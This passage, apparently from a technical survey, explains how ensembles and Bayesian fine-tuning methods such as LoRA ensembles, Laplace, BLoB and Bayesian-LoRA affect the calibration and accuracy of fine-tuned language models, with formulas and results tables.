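Fine-tuning alone brought confidence closer to accuracy but made the ranking of answers worse. Adding RLCR improved both. CalibSFT also lowered ECE on these shifted tasks when used with four other calibration rewards, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.5 points across all five rewards. Damani and colleagues' fine-tuning stage had lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. CalibSFT may have avoided this because it teaches reasoning only from the model's own correct responses.

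*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the RLCR reward and adds stated confidence in the reasoning process to confidence in the answer.

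## Ensembles and Bayesian fine-tuning

Recalibration and new training objectives adjust a single model's confidence, whereas an ensemble averages the predictions of several models. Averaging lowers confidence most on questions where the models disagree. It can also improve accuracy, because the other models' predictions can offset one model's error.

### Why averaging raises entropy

Suppose $M$ models give the distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ over the possible answers to a question, and let $\bar{p}$ be their average. The entropy of the average is

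$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_y \bar{p}(y) \ln \bar{p}(y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big( -\sum_y p_m(y) \ln \bar{p}(y) \Big)$$

The expression in brackets has the same form as the expected loss of a prediction $\bar{p}$ when the true distribution is $p_m$. It therefore splits in the same way, into the entropy of $p_m$ and a KL divergence:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M} \sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{mean entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M} \sum_m \text{KL}(p_m \| \bar{p})}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

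Disagreement is never negative, and it is zero only when all the models give the same distribution. Averaging therefore never takes entropy below the members' mean. Suppose two models each give 95% to one of two options:

| | They choose opposite answers | They choose the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy of the two models | 0.20 nats | 0.20 nats |
| Disagreement | 0.49 nats | 0 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.69 nats | 0.20 nats |
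| Mean log loss of the two models | 1.52 nats | 3.00 nats |
| Log loss of the average | 0.69 nats | 3.00 nats |

Averaging the models' probabilities gives 50–50 when they choose opposite answers, which cuts the log loss by more than half, but it has no effect when they make the same confident error.

The extra entropy from averaging an ensemble's predictions improves calibration only if the members are overconfident. A fully calibrated model's expected loss equals its mean entropy. Averaging several such models lowers the loss and raises the entropy wherever they disagree, so the ensemble is underconfident. Fine-tuned models are often overconfident enough to benefit from averaging.

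### Ensembles of LoRA adapters

A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting weights. In the 2019 comparison of image classifiers, deep ensembles stayed better calibrated than the other methods when images were severely corrupted. Training several large language models takes a lot of compute. Fine-tuned copies also all start from the same pretrained weights, which removes one source of variety.

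Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reduced the storage cost by training several LoRA adapters for one model. Member $m$ has the weights

$$W_m = W + \alpha B_m A_m$$

where $W$ is the frozen pretrained matrix, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $A_m$ and $B_m$ are small trained matrices. $B_m$ starts at zero and $A_m$ at random values, so all members begin with the pretrained model's predictions and then drift apart. The model they used, LLaMA-13b, takes up 25 GB, but each adapter needs only 30 MB. An ensemble of five still has to train five adapters and run the model five times for every answer.

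In tests on six sets of multiple-choice questions, averaging five adapters usually improved both accuracy and ECE. The results below are for the ensembles after 20 epochs, apparently without strong regularisation.

| | Training questions | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83% | 0.06 | 0.58 nats |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 85% | 0.07 | 0.58 nats |
| ARC-Easy | 2,249 | 86% | 0.09 | 0.92 nats |
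| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 69% | 0.19 | 1.46 nats |
| MMLU social sciences | 397 | 60% | 0.28 | 2.72 nats |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 411 | 41% | 0.40 | 4.04 nats |

Giving all four options equal probability would produce a log loss of 1.39 nats. The last three ensembles had higher losses, even though their accuracy was well above the 25% expected from guessing. They had the smallest training sets, which a model can memorise quickly, but their questions were also the hardest.

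Log loss still rose steeply during training on several of these sets when ensembling was used alone, but strong weight decay prevented this. Wang and colleagues applied the decay only to $B_m$, shrinking the matrix by 0.5% to 5% at every step, whereas the default setting shrinks it by 0.00005%. The stronger decay keeps the adapted model close to the pretrained one. It often lowered accuracy somewhat, but combining it with an ensemble gave the lowest log loss.

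Very early stopping and a strong penalty on changed predictions also keep models close to the pretrained one, but they left the ensemble members so similar that averaging them achieved little. Changing the order of the training data improved the ensemble's performance more than changing the adapters' starting values did. Adding members kept improving the results, but by less each time.

Wang and colleagues also tested the ensembles on questions unlike those used for tuning. Averaging improved log loss and ECE on these questions, but it didn't prevent models tuned on CommonsenseQA from losing accuracy on MMLU. In two other comparisons, confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on the unfamiliar questions rose during training in those cases, so lower confidence on them may not have been warranted.

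### Rising loss with steady accuracy

Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, repeated the approach with an ensemble of five LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B. After a few epochs, validation loss and ECE rose while accuracy hardly fell, as had happened with the image classifiers that overfitted their loss. On CommonsenseQA, the ensemble's loss rose much less than a single adapter's because the adapters had become confident in different answers.

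On the two MMLU subjects, the ensemble was not noticeably better than a single adapter. Balabanov and Linander attribute this to the small training sets, which the models overfitted before learning much. Their learning rate on MMLU was also 40 times lower than Wang and colleagues', so their adapters may have stayed more similar to one another.

They then used the entropy identity to examine models tuned on CommonsenseQA and tested on MMLU. On science and mathematics questions, many wrong answers had high entropy but low disagreement, so the adapters were all unsure in the same way. On social science questions, further training lowered the ensemble's entropy and made it confident in some wrong answers, as the overconfidence hypothesis predicts for unfamiliar questions.

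The ensemble tuned on science and mathematics was more uncertain about new questions in those subjects than about CommonsenseQA or social science, which it had not been tuned on. The difficulty of the questions apparently affected entropy and disagreement more than their similarity to the tuning data did.

### Distributions over weights

Bayesian methods aim for a similar average without a separate training run for each member. They describe the weights $\theta$ by a probability distribution, given the fine-tuning data $D$, and average the predictions over it:

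$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, \theta_n)$$

The $N$ sampled sets of weights act as an ensemble, so the same entropy identity applies. No one can compute the exact distribution over weights for a large language model, so each method approximates it differently.

The Laplace method starts from a trained LoRA adapter and places a Gaussian distribution around its weights. The distribution is wider in directions where the training loss is flatter, because the data constrain the weights less there. BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) instead learns the distribution during fine-tuning.

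Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, also learn it during fine-tuning, but put most of the randomness in small matrices, 9 by 9 in their main experiments. Each of the LoRA factors $A$ and $B$ has its own random matrix $U$, and learned projections $T_r$ and $T_c$ expand it to full size:

$$A = T_r\, U\, T_c + \text{noise}$$

Every sample of $U$ gives a different adapter. Training maximises

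$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(D \mid W)\big] - \text{KL}(q \| p)$$

where $W$ stands for the adapted weights, $q$ is the learned distribution and $p$ is a Gaussian prior. The first term rewards a good fit to the data. The second keeps $q$ from shrinking to a single set of weights, which would turn the method back into ordinary LoRA. When Lin and colleagues deliberately made the distribution extremely narrow, accuracy on OpenBookQA was 77.8% and ECE was 0.098, almost the same as with ordinary LoRA. The full method reached 81.6% and 0.057.

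The table compares several methods on Llama-2-7B. The familiar results are averages over six question sets, with a separate model tuned on each. The shifted results are averages for models tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on two other sets of science questions and four MMLU subjects. Times are multiples of those for ordinary LoRA.

| | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: ECE | Shifted: accuracy | Shifted: ECE | Training time | Time per answer |
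|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 75.9% | 0.180 | 52.4% | 0.300 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout | 75.6% | 0.173 | 52.1% | 0.295 | 4 | 4 |
| Checkpoints from one run | 75.7% | 0.152 | 51.8% | 0.254 | 1 | 3 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 0.064 | 53.0% | 0.147 | – | – |
| Laplace | 76.1% | 0.048 | 53.1% | 0.129 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| BLoB | 77.6% | 0.051 | 52.6% | 0.153 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 78.0% | 0.050 | 53.5% | 0.124 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

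BLoB's time is for four samples, but its accuracy and ECE are for ten, so those results cost more than the table suggests.

All three Bayesian methods cut ECE on shifted questions by roughly half or more. So did temperature scaling, which adds almost no computation. Bayesian-LoRA's ECE was only 0.023 lower than temperature scaling's on average, though the gap was larger on law questions (0.165 for Bayesian-LoRA against 0.227). Averaging checkpoints from a single run reduced ECE much less, probably because successive checkpoints make similar errors.

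Bayesian-LoRA was 3.9 points more accurate than ordinary LoRA on OpenBookQA but only 1.0 point more accurate on the shifted questions, where the difference ranged from 3.7 points lower in engineering to 4.3 points higher in computer science. The method therefore improved calibration on unfamiliar questions far more than it improved robustness.

It also improved calibration in larger models tuned for mathematics. ECE fell from 0.122 to 0.058 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 0.090 to 0.063 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points for the first and 0.1 for the second.

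Lin and colleagues estimate that a deep ensemble of three models takes three times as much training time, memory and computation per answer as ordinary LoRA. Their main comparison doesn't include the ensemble's accuracy or calibration. An ensemble of adapters can use less than three times the memory, because its members can share the pretrained weights and train one after another.

### Errors that all members share

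Every method that averages models depends on their disagreement, so it matters how much of their error that disagreement reveals. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this in November 2026 with 72 groups of public base models of up to 671 billion parameters. Some groups contained the same model trained from different random seeds, which change the starting weights and usually the order of the data. Others combined models from successive releases.

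They split the members' reducible loss, the part that a perfect model would not have, into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar{L} - E}_{\text{reducible loss}} = \underbrace{\bar{L} - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{invisible}}$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the members' mean loss, $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the ensemble's loss and $E$ is the irreducible entropy of the text. The visible part is the loss that combining the models removes. The invisible part remains because all the members share it, for instance when they are all too small to represent the pattern that predicts the next word.

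The researchers mainly combined models by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to one. With this method, the visible part equals the mean KL divergence from the ensemble to its members, which can be calculated without knowing the actual next token. Ordinary averaging gave similar trends.

On web text from August 2026, only about 5% to 15% of the reducible loss of models trained from different seeds was visible as disagreement between them. The models had mostly failed to learn the same things, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

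Disagreement fell slowly as models grew, scaling as $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ was between 0.08 and 0.20. The invisible part fell faster, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33. In one family, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by about 31% and the invisible part by about 43%. The visible share therefore grew with size, rising in the Delphi family from 9.3% at 447 million parameters to 14.4% at 9.7 billion.

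Extending these curves to a trillion parameters gives a visible share of 13% to 33%, depending on the family. The estimate is uncertain because no one knows the irreducible entropy of text, and across its plausible values the range widens to 10% to 42%. If the irreducible entropy were close to zero, the share would shrink with model size instead.

### Missing knowledge and overconfidence

Invisible error doesn't necessarily mean overconfidence, because a calibrated model that lacks some knowledge spreads its probability across more answers, and its own entropy already reflects the gap.

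The base models came close to this ideal. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 of them, adjusting only the probability of the top token lowered the loss by at most 0.044%, and more flexible corrections also reduced it only slightly. These reductions are lower limits on the calibration error, since a better correction might reduce the loss further. But ECE was also low, at 0.004 to 0.016 for the Pythia models and 0.006 to 0.013 for the Qwen models.

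Base models therefore have little overconfidence for an ensemble to correct. Fine-tuning on a small dataset produces more, but averaging can't correct the part that all the members share.

Disagreement between models can still help separate missing knowledge from text that is hard for any model to predict. The researchers estimated the reducible loss in each context by comparing the models with a stronger one. For the largest models tested in four public families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this estimate, compared with 10% to 27% for a single model's entropy. Entropy explained more of the variation for the researchers' own very small models.

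### Specialised text and the cost of more models

The study also tested models on chess games, folk tunes in text notation, chemical structures written as strings, and formal mathematical proofs. Models disagreed more on this text than on ordinary web pages, sometimes several times as much. Disagreement still fell as a power of model size, though at different rates.

The gain from combining models was also larger on the specialised material. Many ensembles had a lower loss there than a single larger model with the same total number of parameters or the same training compute. On ordinary web text, most ensembles did worse than the larger model. The members were already nearly calibrated, at least on web text, so this is evidence that averaging can improve the predictions themselves on unusual inputs, as well as their calibration. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured log loss, not accuracy,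 and some of the specialised material may have been in the training data.

A deep ensemble of $S$ models needs $S$ times as much training and $S$ times as much computation per token as a single model. The study predicts that splitting a fixed budget between two models will eventually work better than using it all for one, because disagreement between the models shrinks more slowly than the remaining loss. The predicted crossover is between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per model for one family, and above 2.9 trillion for another family under a different budget rule. These ranges are so wide that the prediction is a poor guide for planning a particular model.

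### How shared training reduces disagreement

LoRA ensembles avoid most of this cost by sharing the pretrained model. To measure what they lose, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained models of up to 170 million parameters that predict text one byte at a time. They copied each model partway through training, then continued training the copy on the same remaining data in a different order. If the two models shared a fraction $f$ of their training, the share of disagreement they lost, compared with independently trained models, was approximately

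$$0.86 f^{0.45}$$

Two models that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of their disagreement. If they separate with a tenth of training left, the formula predicts a loss of 82%. The formula must fail for separations near the end of training, since models that share all their training can't disagree.

Adapters reduced disagreement further. The researchers froze models after 62.5% of the training and trained two LoRA adapters on the rest. The two adapted models disagreed only 9% to 18% as much as an independent pair, compared with 25% to 38% for pairs that updated all their weights. Even the combined adapters had a higher loss than one model that had continued training normally, so their close agreement didn't mean that they had little left to learn.

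Directly rewarding disagreement between models didn't solve the problem. In pairs of models with all weights fine-tuned, the reward raised disagreement by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. But the mean loss of the two models in each pair also rose, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the extra benefit from combining them.

The adapter experiment used small models, one training recipe and a continuation of pretraining. Fine-tuning on a few thousand repeated questions may make adapters differ more, as the gains on CommonsenseQA suggest. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also mention Mühlematter and colleagues, who found good diversity and calibration in LoRA ensembles for classification. That work compared the ensembles with other models that shared pretraining, not with independently pretrained ones. LoRA ensembles can therefore correct for differences that arise during fine-tuning, but errors from the shared pretrained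 model are likely to remain in every member.

### Several prompts for one model

An ensemble can also use one set of weights and vary the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt's wording or its worked examples, then combined the predictions. Unlike repeated sampling from a fixed prompt, this also tests how much an answer depends on how the question is presented.

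One study of tasks with little training data found poor calibration with every learning method tested, with or without fine-tuning. Combining predictions improved calibration, while performance stayed comparable or improved. The study recommends combining them by maximum probability. The entropy identity applies only to averages, so it doesn't guarantee that this rule raises entropy.

Prompt ensembles need no extra training, but each additional prompt requires another run of the model, and long worked examples make each run take more computation. All the predictions come from the same weights, so if the model gives the same wrong answer under every prompt, the ensemble will give it too. The improvement on tasks with little data doesn't show that prompt ensembles preserve accuracy or calibration under input shift.
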